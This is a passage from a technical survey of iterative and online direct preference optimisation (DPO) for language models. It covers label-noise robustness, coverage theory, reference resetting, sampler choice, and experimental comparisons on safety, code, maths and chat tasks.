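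*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines three remedies in a method called DPO-COV. Each pair gets an adjustable noise term that can account for a suspicious label, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit. Minimising over this term limits the weight of any pair to $\lambda$ (times $\beta$), so a label that strongly contradicts the policy can't dominate an update. A supervised term on the chosen responses guards against drift, as in the earlier work on overoptimisation, and a length penalty counters the common bias toward longer responses.

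In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained on about 7,000 preference pairs and compared with GPT-4 on a length-adjusted benchmark. The full method won 7.6% of comparisons, compared with 7.3% for the length penalty alone, 7.0% for the noise term alone, 6.3% for ordinary DPO and 5.5% for the supervised term alone. These differences are small, and the experiment used the dataset's own labels, whose noise rate is unknown, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method handles corrupted labels.

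For both offline and online training, the theory bounds the policy's shortfall by a coverage factor multiplied by a term that grows with total corruption. Offline, the coverage factor depends on how well the existing pairs cover the best policy's responses. The online version reverses the sign of the supervised term to encourage exploration, and its factor depends only on whether some policy could cover the responses of all the others. Exploration therefore relaxes the coverage requirement but does not remove the corruption term. For the shortfall to vanish at the usual rate, total corruption can grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of pairs. An annotator who keeps mislabelling 20% of pairs exceeds that limit both offline and online.

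## How iterative DPO regenerates and relabels responses

Better labels and more cautious losses mostly leave the responses in the dataset as they are. Iterative DPO replaces the responses too, so that the annotator judges what the policy has recently learned to write. One round has six steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts, which can be the same in every round.
2. Sample $K$ responses to each prompt from the latest policy, where $K$ is at least 2.
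3. Have an annotator score or compare the responses.
4. Form preference pairs, skipping prompts whose responses are identical or tied.
5. Train the policy on the new pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, with or without older pairs.
6. Return to step 1 with the trained policy.

Iterative DPO uses the same loss as offline DPO and changes only the data. Because the policy generates the responses, the developer needs only prompts to start. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts from existing preference datasets without the recorded responses.

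### Reversing the drift

In the earlier three-response example, policy B gave the unjudged response $y_3$ 89.9% of the time, the good response $y_1$ 10% of the time and the rejected $y_2$ 0.1% of the time. The probability that two samples from policy B contain one $y_1$ and one $y_3$ is $2 \times 0.10 \times 0.899$, or about 18%, compared with 2% under the reference policy, which rarely gives $y_3$. Comparing these two responses could correct the drift, and the drift has made this pair nine times as common. Most of the other pairs contain $y_3$ twice and are useless. Sampling eight responses instead of two raises the chance of getting both $y_1$ and $y_3$ to 57%.

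Suppose annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$ 90% of the time. Policy B's implicit rewards give $y_1$ a 37% chance of winning, so a label favouring $y_1$ has a weight of $0.63\beta$ in the update, and one favouring $y_3$ has a weight of $0.37\beta$. With the original reference and $\beta = 0.1$, if training continues until the implied chance reaches 90%, $y_1$ becomes more than 80 billion times as probable as $y_3$. If $y_3$ were the better response, the same procedure would reinforce the drift.

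The new pairs also have a gap, since only about 0.2% of them compare $y_2$ with another response. If a developer trains a fresh copy of the starting model on these pairs alone, the data contain almost no evidence against $y_2$, which the starting model produces 49% of the time. Keeping the first round's pairs in the data solves this. Continuing from policy B's weights also helps, since policy B rarely produces $y_2$, but training on other responses may still raise $y_2$'s probability because all responses share the same weights.

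Iterative DPO resembles DAgger (dataset aggregation), a 2011 algorithm for imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. A program trained only on recordings of a good driver has no examples of driving from the edge of the road, so it hasn't learned to recover when a small mistake takes it there. DAgger lets the program drive, asks the expert what to do in the situations that arise, adds the answers to the dataset and retrains on everything collected so far. Both methods collect new data based on the learner's mistakes, but DAgger's expert supplies the right action, while DPO's annotator can only pick the better of the available responses.

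### Choosing an annotator

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so iterative DPO usually uses a program as the annotator. For maths problems with known answers, Lanchantin and colleagues used a checker that recognises different ways of writing the same result. Open-ended prompts need a reward model or an AI judge.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a version of iterative DPO in which a separate preference model learns from the offline pairs and then labels the new responses. The paper reports that this model classified generated pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, which is a reason not to have the policy label its own responses with that reward. But Guo and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on old pairs has had no feedback on the new policy's responses either. Using a separate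 model therefore moves some of the distribution shift from the policy to the annotator.

Guo and colleagues' method, online AI feedback, uses a general-purpose language model as the judge. The judge compares each pair of responses in both orders, and the method averages the two results to cancel any bias toward the first or second position. Developers can change what the judge rewards by rewriting its instructions, whereas a reward model would need retraining. When Guo and colleagues instructed the judge to prefer shorter responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and quality remained above that of the supervised fine-tuned model.

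The judge can also score each response separately instead of picking a winner. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Direct Advantage Regression* that AI scores agreed with people's judgements more than AI picks did. Scoring also takes fewer judgements when $K$ is large. Ranking eight responses takes eight scores, while comparing every pair takes 28 judgements.

### Forming the pairs

With $K = 2$ there is only one possible pair. With more samples, a common choice is to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin and colleagues did this for chat prompts because they considered it simple and stable. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst of eight responses is 2.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 between two random ones. Wider gaps make labels clearer, but choosing the extremes can also select responses that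 the annotator scored wrongly.

An automatic checker gives only right or wrong, so "best" and "worst" aren't well defined. On maths problems, Lanchantin and colleagues instead paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one and skipped the prompt if all responses were correct or all were wrong. For a model that solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of getting a usable pair is

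$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

If each response is correct with probability $p$, the chance that eight samples include both a correct and an incorrect response is 99% at $p = 0.5$ but 8% at $p = 0.01$. Problems that are too hard or too easy therefore rarely yield a preference pair, and about half of the maths prompts in each batch dropped out in the reported experiments. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one instead of using a single random pair made no substantial difference.

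*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses another scheme, which pairs the best of $K$ responses with one ordinary sample. The paper uses a very simple model in which each prompt has one correct numerical answer and the policy's answers are normally distributed around some other value. If that value is far from the correct one relative to the spread, taking the best of $K$ increases both the gradient and the curvature of the loss, which should speed up training. Near the correct answer the benefit is less clear, because the curvature falls to at most about three quarters of its value under ordinary sampling. Best-of-$K$ selection may therefore be most useful in early rounds.

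### Keeping or resetting the reference

DPO measures change from a reference policy. At the start of each round, the developer can keep the original reference or replace it with the latest policy. In the worked case, this choice matters most when the preference is weak. If $y_1$ and $y_3$ are equally good, fresh labels split evenly between them. With the original reference, DPO returns $y_3$ to about 4%, its initial share relative to $y_1$. With policy B as the reference, the evenly split labels cause no change, so $y_3$ stays at the 90% share it reached by accident in earlier training.

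If annotators prefer $y_1$ 55% of the time, DPO with the original reference cuts $y_3$ to about 0.5% and keeps it there. With a reset before every round, $y_3$ falls to 55%, 14%, 2% and 0.3% in successive rounds. Repeated resets therefore undo the drift, but they go past the optimal policy under the RLHF objective and keep strengthening a slight preference until the other response is gone.

Kim, Yun and colleagues give the general formula. If each round solves its objective perfectly and then becomes the next reference, the policy after $k$ rounds is

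$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A single round with $\beta/k$ in place of $\beta$ would reach the same policy. As $k$ grows, this policy gives only the highest-scoring response, so they recommend keeping the original reference.

Such a collapse is harmless when there is only one right answer, as in the model used by Kim, Bai and colleagues. They reset the reference every round and prove that the policy converges to the correct answer while its variance shrinks to zero. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting variance of 1, five rounds remove about 99% of both the error and the variance. But a request for a poem has many good answers, and a policy that always writes the same one has learned the wrong distribution.

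The reference can also be reset partially. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies references proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$, where $\pi_t$ is the latest policy. Setting $\alpha = 0$ keeps the original reference, and $\alpha = 1$ resets it fully. The main theorems concern IPO, but a parallel analysis of DPO reaches the same qualitative conclusions. If responses have a consistent ranking, a full reset eventually puts all probability on the top one. A partial reset avoids this, but concentration still grows with $1/(1-\alpha)$, a factor of 10 at $\alpha = 0.9$. If preferences form a cycle, a full reset can make the policy shift endlessly from one response to the next. A smaller $\alpha$ and a larger share of samples from a fixed source both make the process more stable, which is another reason to mix in old pairs.

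On maths problems, however, Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO was more likely to collapse into very short responses, with lower reward on validation problems, if they did not update the reference. Fast training also increased the risk. They suspect the mix of very short and very long responses in their data caused the collapse. These results are compatible with the collapse formula, which describes the eventual result of many fully trained rounds, while the maths results concern stability over a limited number of updates. Some loss of variety may also be acceptable on a task with checkable answers.

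### From rounds to single steps

Iterative DPO and online AI feedback differ mainly in how many updates the policy gets before generating new responses, which Lanchantin and colleagues call $s$. In iterative DPO, a round with one pass over 10,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes 78 updates, so $s$ is 78. In online AI feedback, $s$ is 1, so each batch of pairs is used for one update.

When the policy generates new responses at every step, its weights affect both the loss and the responses used to compute it. Guo and colleagues ignore the effect on the responses and treat each new pair as fixed data when they compute the gradient. The update is then the same as the one offline DPO would make on that pair.

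Short intervals keep the data closer to the policy, but the generator must wait for every update. With longer intervals, it can answer all of an interval's prompts in parallel while training continues elsewhere. Lanchantin and colleagues found little difference in quality between $s = 1$ and moderately larger values, but the safe range depended on the task. $s = 100$ worked well on maths, but they found it too unstable on chat, where they had only 1,000 prompts and 32 updates already used every prompt once.

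### How one batch improves the next

Kim, Yun and colleagues prove that later rounds of iterative DPO can be much more informative than the first, even though the method explores only passively. They call the mechanism the coverage improvement principle. A large enough batch moves the policy closer to the target, and the updated policy then generates data that cover the target better, so the next batch of the same size produces a smaller error.

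Their policies have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features of a response and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. The starting policy has $\theta = 0$, and the target $\theta^*$ lies within a distance $R$ of it. Coverage here depends on features. For a policy at distance $r$ from the target, $C(r)$ limits how much more the features can vary, in any direction, among the target's responses than among the policy's own. It equals 1 at the target and is never more than $e^{2r}$.

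If the policy is within $r_k$ of the target and the next round has $n$ pairs, then with high probability the new distance is at most $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A}{n}\, C(r_k)$$

The factor $A$ combines the number of features, the range of the rewards and some logarithms. The table shows the formula's results over five rounds, assuming $C(r) = e^{2r}$, a starting coverage constant of 1,000 and $A/n = 0.0025$.

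| Round | Distance before | Coverage constant of the round's data | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45 | 1,000 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 1.6 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.064 | 1.1 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.053 | 1.1 | 0.053 |

Nearly all the improvement comes in the first three rounds. After that the coverage is almost perfect, and only larger batches would reduce the error further. If the developer instead took all five batches from the starting policy, the coverage constant would stay at 1,000 and the same formula would give a distance of 0.71.

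The batches must be large enough for the first round to make progress. With a fifth as many pairs per round, the formula gives 3.5 after round 1, slightly worse than the start, and the guarantee fails. Poor initial coverage still limits on-policy training, but much less in each round after the first.

### Ten million pairs or a hundred thousand

Kim, Yun and colleagues also prove a lower bound for offline learning. For any method that uses only pairs sampled from the starting policy, there are problems on which reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, where $C = C(R)$ is the starting coverage constant. The bound applies to more than DPO, so a better offline loss can't avoid it. For on-policy DPO, the total is on the order of the larger of

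$$\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{and} \quad C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}$$

with further logarithms left out. Take $C = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Offline learning needs about ten million pairs, ignoring constants. The coverage term for on-policy DPO is only about 5,800, but $C$ can't exceed $e^{2R}$, so $R$ must be at least 3.45 and the other term is at least 119,000. On-policy DPO therefore needs roughly 120,000 pairs, some 80 times fewer than offline learning.

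The paper calls the difference exponential, and its introduction gives the on-policy total as $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which would be about 4,600 pairs here. This describes only the number of pairs needed to make up for poor coverage, which grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ offline and with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ on-policy. At high precision both totals grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the on-policy advantage approaches a constant factor of about $C/R^2$. That factor is still very large if the starting policy covers the target badly, but modest if it covers the target well.

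The best schedule may use batches of different sizes. Kim, Yun and colleagues show that, under a slightly stronger assumption about how coverage grows, batches can shrink after the first round as long as the last one is large. The first batch has to overcome poor coverage, while the last provides precision.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The features are fixed, whereas a real language model's features change as it trains. Some setting of the weights must reproduce the target policy exactly, and the target's own responses must vary along every feature. Each round must find the best weights for its data. The annotator must follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards, or the policy converges to the annotator's preferences instead. $\beta$ must be small enough relative to $1/R$ to keep rewards within a moderate range, or the number of pairs grows by a further exponential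 factor. The offline bound is a worst case, built around a starting policy that rarely gives the informative responses.

Offline data from a different source would have a different coverage constant, and Kim, Yun and colleagues use this in a hybrid method. Half of each round's pairs come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, which they choose in advance to make the features vary as usefully as possible. The method needs only two rounds, and the number of pairs it needs no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. Computing the distribution requires optimising over the possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for free text without approximation. Still, the result shows that offline data are weak because of which responses they contain, rather than their age.

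### Testing the coverage theory

Kim, Yun and colleagues tested the theory by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as the annotator. In each of five rounds, the policy generated two new responses to every prompt. The offline baseline made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy models improved quickly, while the offline ones levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

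The baseline controls for the annotator, the initial responses and the amount of training. It doesn't control for the number of judgements, because the on-policy models trained on five times as many distinct pairs. A baseline trained on five times as many pairs from the starting policy would have tested directly whether responses from an improved policy are more informative.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

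| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

The gains shrink from 7.9 points to 3.3 and then 2.3. Fast convergence would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary diminishing returns, so the experiment is stronger evidence that new rounds help than that convergence is as fast as predicted. Offline DPO did slightly better on some other tests, including TruthfulQA (57.2% compared with 55.5%), which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

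REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward instead of preference labels, resets its reference every round. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in round 3 and fell to 42.9% by round 5. A modified version subtracts the implicit reward already learned before each new round, so that the same reward isn't counted repeatedly. Its win rate was still rising in round 5, when it reached 44.1%. These results fit the collapse formula, but the differences are small and the two versions used different settings of $\beta$.

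### How the sampler affects convergence

The choice of response pairs affects how fast DPO learns, even with unlimited labels. Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, isolate this effect by giving each response its own score and assuming that every gradient is exact. They measure error as the difference between two responses' true reward gap and their implicit reward gap.

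If the sampler picks both responses uniformly at random, the error after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$, a bound that shrinks by a constant factor with each update. A mixed sampler draws some pairs uniformly and others so that one response tends to have a high implicit reward and the other a low one. The error is then at most $0.611^{2^T - 1}$, a bound that roughly squares with each update. After five updates, the bound is about 0.07 for uniform sampling and 0.0000002 for mixed sampling.

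The improvement comes from the shape of the logistic function. A DPO gradient depends on the error in a preference probability, and when two rewards are far apart, a given error in the reward gap changes that probability less. Pairs with wide gaps therefore produce weaker corrections than they should. The mixed sampler compensates by choosing them more often, in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(\Delta)} = 2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta}$$

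where $\Delta$ is the gap. A pair with a gap of 1 appears about 1.27 times as often as a tied pair. With the right learning rate, the main part of the error then cancels in a single update and only terms of the order of its square remain.

Shi and colleagues use this theory to interpret existing methods. Pairing the best response with the worst approximates the part of a mixed sampler that favours wide gaps, and so does pairing a response from the current policy with one from the reference. Sampling both responses from the current policy, or both from the reference, corresponds to uniform sampling. These two choices have the same type of convergence in the theory because exact gradients remove the problem of rare responses. The advantage that Kim, Yun and colleagues find for on-policy data arises because the number of pairs is limited.

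For language models, Shi and colleagues draw some pairs from the current policy alone. In the other pairs, one response comes from a distribution that exaggerates how training has changed the policy from the reference model, and the other comes from a distribution halfway between the two models. They can approximate both distributions by combining the next-token scores of the policy and the reference model. The table shows win rates against the reference model on test prompts after three rounds.

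| Sampler | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses from the reference | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Most of the gain comes from sampling from the current policy. The mixed sampler adds 2.4 points on one dataset and 0.9 on the other, where the standard deviation across its runs was 1.7. The same reward model labelled the pairs and determined the win rates, so the results show how well each sampler helps the policy satisfy that reward model, not whether people would prefer the policy's responses.

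The sampler can also change which policy DPO converges to. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that, with unlimited data and every response having some chance of appearing, DPO's solution is the same for all samplers only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Otherwise no set of rewards fits every comparison, and DPO fits the common ones best, which makes its fit to the rare ones worse. Moving from old pairs to on-policy pairs then changes which comparisons the policy gets right, and more data from either source would not remove the difference.

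## What regeneration repaired in experiments

In theory, new pairs from an improved policy carry more information than old ones. Experimental results are harder to interpret because most experiments change several things when they regenerate the data. A 2024 study by Xu and colleagues is worth examining in detail because it covers data mismatch, disputed pairs and regeneration.

### Safety training in rounds

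SafeRLHF is a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons. Each pair has one label for helpfulness and one for safety, and the experts also marked each response as safe or unsafe. Xu and colleagues merged these into a single preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and scored the results with models not used in training. In the table, helpfulness is relative to Beaver, an officially released model.

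| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after supervised training on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
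| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 99.9% | −3.26 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the starting model | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after supervised training on safe responses | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Supervised training on the dataset's safe responses reduced the mismatch between model and data, and the safety rate after DPO rose from 55.4% to 71.8%. Not all of this gain came from DPO working better. The paper also lists a supervised Llama-2 model with a safety rate of 52.1%, presumably the one trained on safe responses. If so, 10.5 of the 16.4 points were already present before DPO began.

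Filtering out pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe then brought the rate to 95.8% without any new responses. The labels on these pairs need not be wrong, although Xu and colleagues describe the pairs as noisy or controversial. When both responses are unsafe, the label correctly favours the less unsafe one, but DPO then raises the probability of an unsafe response. Helpfulness collapsed after the filtering, because it decides the label only when both responses are safe. The remaining pairs reward only safety, and a refusal is always safe. A model trained with PPO on the same filtered data often declined to answer.

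Iterative DPO started from the model trained on safe responses, sampled new responses from it and used a learned reward model to label them. One round reached 86.7%, about 15 points more than DPO on the dataset's own pairs. This gain can't be attributed to sampling alone, because the round replaced the labels as well as the responses and there was no control run with the old pairs relabelled. Later rounds also replaced the reference model with the latest policy and added more training.

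Helpfulness also fell with regeneration, from −1.62 with the dataset's pairs to −3.22 after one round, and had barely recovered by the fourth. Comparing iterative DPO with PPO's +1.69 understates the gap, because that PPO run started from the Alpaca model. PPO reached +4.47 when it started from the model trained on safe responses. PPO also relied on a learned reward model, so such feedback can evidently improve helpfulness as well as safety.

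The gains were smaller on HH-RLHF dialogue. An outside reward model scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. But GPT-4 preferred DPO and iterative DPO each to the dataset's chosen responses on 55 of 100 prompts.

### Accurate tests and failing programs

If wrong labels were the main problem, DPO should do well on programming, where test cases show almost without error whether a program works. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama models on two collections of problems, CodeContests and APPS. For CodeContests, the model writes 1,000 programs per problem, and ten of them are run on hidden tests. For APPS, it gets five attempts. The table shows the share of problems the 34-billion-parameter model solved.

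| Training | CodeContests | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 15.2% | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| DPO | 0.0% | – | – | – |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO | 22.4% | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Ordinary DPO on CodeContests used pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. After one pass over these pairs, the model solved no problems and produced many meaningless snippets of code. The labels were almost certainly right, but they covered only the programs in the dataset. Nobody tested the meaningless snippets during training, so the data gave the model no training signal against them.

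Iterative DPO still performed worse than the supervised model, even though it tested the model's own programs. The way the pairs were built for APPS probably explains part of this. The model wrote five programs for each problem, and if none of them passed, a correct solution from the dataset was used as the chosen response. If the training problems were as hard as the test problems, this happened for about 61% of introductory problems, 90% of interview problems and 96% of competition problems. The policy can lower the loss on such pairs by favouring features that distinguish dataset solutions from the model's programs, such as layout or variable names, without getting better at programming. PPO learns little from a problem when every attempt fails, but it doesn't train on outside text.

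When the model generates both programs, they may differ by only a line or two. Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs this similar tends to lower the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one, even when the label is correct.

Tuning may also explain some of DPO's failure. With small batches, PPO lowered the introductory score from 38.6% to 18.0%, and it reached 44.4% only after three changes to the implementation. Fresh samples and near-perfect feedback were therefore not enough for PPO either. Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO, but they probably tuned it less than PPO.

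### Bringing the model to the data

DPO seems to need either regeneration, which makes the data more like the model's own outputs, or supervised training on the chosen responses, which makes the model's outputs more like the data. In a further APPS test, Xu and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO solved 0.24% of problems when training started from the pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from the fine-tuned one. With PPO, the figures were 13.8% and 15.1%.

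Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, explain why chosen responses that the policy didn't generate are hard to learn. Suppose the policy gives such a response a probability of $10^{-60}$, and a few updates raise this to $10^{-40}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit reward has risen by $0.1 \times \log 10^{20} \approx 4.6$. Even if the rejected response's probability hasn't changed, the pair's weight in the update has dropped from $0.5\beta$ to $0.01\beta$. The pair now has little effect on training, though the policy still has almost no chance of producing the chosen response. This is a problem only if similar responses also remain improbable, which is likely when the response's author writes very differently from the model.

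In one experiment, researchers had GPT-4V correct errors in a model's image descriptions with as few changes as possible, then trained the model on the corrected versions before running DPO. With 4,800 examples, the method reduced the rate of invented details by a further 13.26% on one benchmark and 5.39% on another, compared with the best earlier method, which used 16,000. They also changed the DPO loss, so the preliminary training may not account for the whole improvement.

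### Offline, semi-online and online training compared

Lanchantin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison of old and new responses. They changed when the responses were generated and kept the same annotator. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The annotator was an automatic checker for maths, with about 257,000 problems, and a reward model for chat, with 1,000 prompts from real conversations. They also ran GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

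The table shows accuracy on two sets of maths problems and scores on two chat benchmarks, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Responses come from | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Starting model only (offline DPO) | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Model refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| Model refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
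| Model refreshed every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| Current model (online DPO) | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| Current model (GRPO) | 58.1% | 38.8% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved performance on all four benchmarks, but by less than online DPO. Its gain was 56% of online DPO's on MATH-500, 44% on NuminaMath, 46% on Arena-Hard and 24% on AlpacaEval 2. The 3.2-point gap between the two methods on NuminaMath is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

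The maths runs have a confound that also affected the SafeRLHF experiment. Semi-online and online DPO updated the reference policy along with the generator, while offline DPO kept the original one. On chat, all the DPO runs kept the original reference and the gap was wider, so updating the reference can't be the main reason for the gap. The runs probably also used a similar number of judgements, since the paper tracks how varied the offline run's samples were through training, which suggests that the unchanged starting model kept generating new ones. The summarising experiment by Kim, Yun and colleagues lacked this control.

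The chat result depends on an unusual amount of repetition. Training ran for 1,500 updates with 32 prompts in each, so every prompt came up about 48 times. Samples from the same older model must add less and less over so many passes, so offline DPO might have fallen less far behind with more prompts.

The data didn't need refreshing at every step. On maths, a refresh every 100 updates, or 6,400 prompts, was enough. On chat, a refresh every 5 or 10 updates came close to fully online training, apart from a lower Arena-Hard score at 10. These results don't show how long a developer can safely wait, because the maths experiment tested no interval between 100 updates and never refreshing. A traditional round of iterative DPO, with one pass over all the maths problems, would take about 4,000 updates, which falls in this untested range.

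Which skills improved also depended on which responses the annotator judged. Online DPO on chat prompts alone cut MATH-500 accuracy from the starting model's 47.4% to 35.0%. Fresh responses to chat prompts exposed few of the maths mistakes the model was learning to make. Training on chat and maths prompts together gave 57.3% on MATH-500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

### What regeneration costs

New pairs cost computing time for generation and judging. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 graphics processors for training and 8 more for generation.

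Generating responses costs much more when they involve actions in the outside world. In a trial run for *OffSeeker*, the web research agent, 50 steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees and took roughly 17 to 25 hours, at 20 to 30 minutes per step. DPO on the single batch of attempts described earlier improved scores on all six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points.

The paper's title claims that online reinforcement learning is "not all you need". OffSeeker beat WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained online, on three of the six benchmarks. It lost on the other three, including by 26.6 to 31.8 on a Chinese web-browsing test. The two agents learned from different data, so their scores are weak evidence about the training method. Comparisons of the same agent before and after online training are better evidence, but the results varied. DeepDive-9B changed by −0.6 to +3.0 points, while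 the much larger WebSailor-v2 gained 6.7 to 15.8. OffSeeker's experiment does show that one batch of its own attempts was useful, and that most of its ability came from supervised training.

The paper puts the search fees for OffSeeker's offline training at zero, but this excludes the cost of collecting the data. At the paper's rates of 15 searches per task and $1 per 1,000 searches, the 33,000 supervised examples would have cost about $500. Others can reuse these examples, whereas each online run incurs new search fees.

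### Iterative gains without new responses

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* examines how much of iterative DPO's gain comes from the separate preference model that labels the new responses. The main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on single-turn prompts from HH-RLHF. A "golden" reward model defined the true preferences, labelled the original pairs and scored the final policies. The preference model learned only from those original pairs.

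The preference model has no more information than DPO, but it may generalise better. When the researchers flipped labels at random, a policy trained through its implicit reward could memorise them all, while the preference model did no better than chance. A model that can't memorise wrong labels has to learn a pattern that many labels share.

The proposed method, distilled preference probability policy optimisation (DP3O), brings this advantage to offline training. It fits the preference model and then uses its estimate $\hat p$ of the chance that the chosen response is better. In place of a certain win for the chosen response, the policy trains towards

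$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

DP3O softens preference labels without generating responses. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a label to which the preference model assigns a probability of 90% becomes a target of 0.95, and one assigned 20% becomes 0.60. This resembles cDPO, except that the amount of softening varies by pair.

The table shows win rates, averaged over comparisons with the supervised model and with the dataset's chosen responses.

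| Method | No flipped labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

On clean labels, DP3O closed half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO in about a third of the extra time. The paper calls DP3O and iterative DPO comparable, which seems generous for this experiment, though it also reports similar performance on Mistral-7B in about half the time. So half of the iterative gain required no new responses, and the rest may have come from the new responses or from pairing the best of eight with the worst.

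This is also one of the few experiments to vary both the noise rate and the source of the responses. Iterative DPO's lead over DPO shrank from 9.4 points to 5.3 at 30% noise, whereas it should have grown if noise were especially harmful without exploration. At 45% noise, iterative DPO was 26 points behind and got worse with each round, from 19.3% to 12.8% to 11.3%. The annotator had learned from the same corrupted labels, so the new pairs contained new responses but no independent judgement. The result shows that regeneration doesn't protect against noise by itself, though fresh human labels might still help.

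### Good responses from other models

Some of the strongest results for offline DPO come from data that the trained model did not generate. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used a reward model to sort responses to each prompt into five levels of quality, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairings. Pairing the best responses with the worst on about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.7% to 36.5%. The quality of the chosen response mattered more than that of the rejected one. Changing only the chosen response, from the best to a low-quality one, reduced the win rate to 25.8%, while changing only the rejected response, from the worst to a high-quality one, reduced it to 33.6%.

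The paper also tests a partial form of regeneration, in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. This turns out to be nearly the same as supervised training. When $\beta$ is small, every pair has a weight of about $\beta/2$, so the average push away from rejected responses depends on

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

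The policy's response probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of that sum is zero. Pushing down the policy's own samples with equal weight therefore has no effect on average, which leaves only the pull towards the chosen responses and a small KL penalty. In the experiments, this form of DPO reached 37.6%, close to the 35.8% from supervised training on the same chosen responses. Regenerating only the rejected responses gains little because the preference judgement never compares two responses that the policy might generate.

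A small share of on-policy data helped when mixed with good offline pairs. Adding 10% on-policy data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and adding 20% was no better. When the offline pairs had poor chosen responses, the same 10% raised the win rate by only 1.9 points. By this measure, good responses from other models contributed more than on-policy data did.

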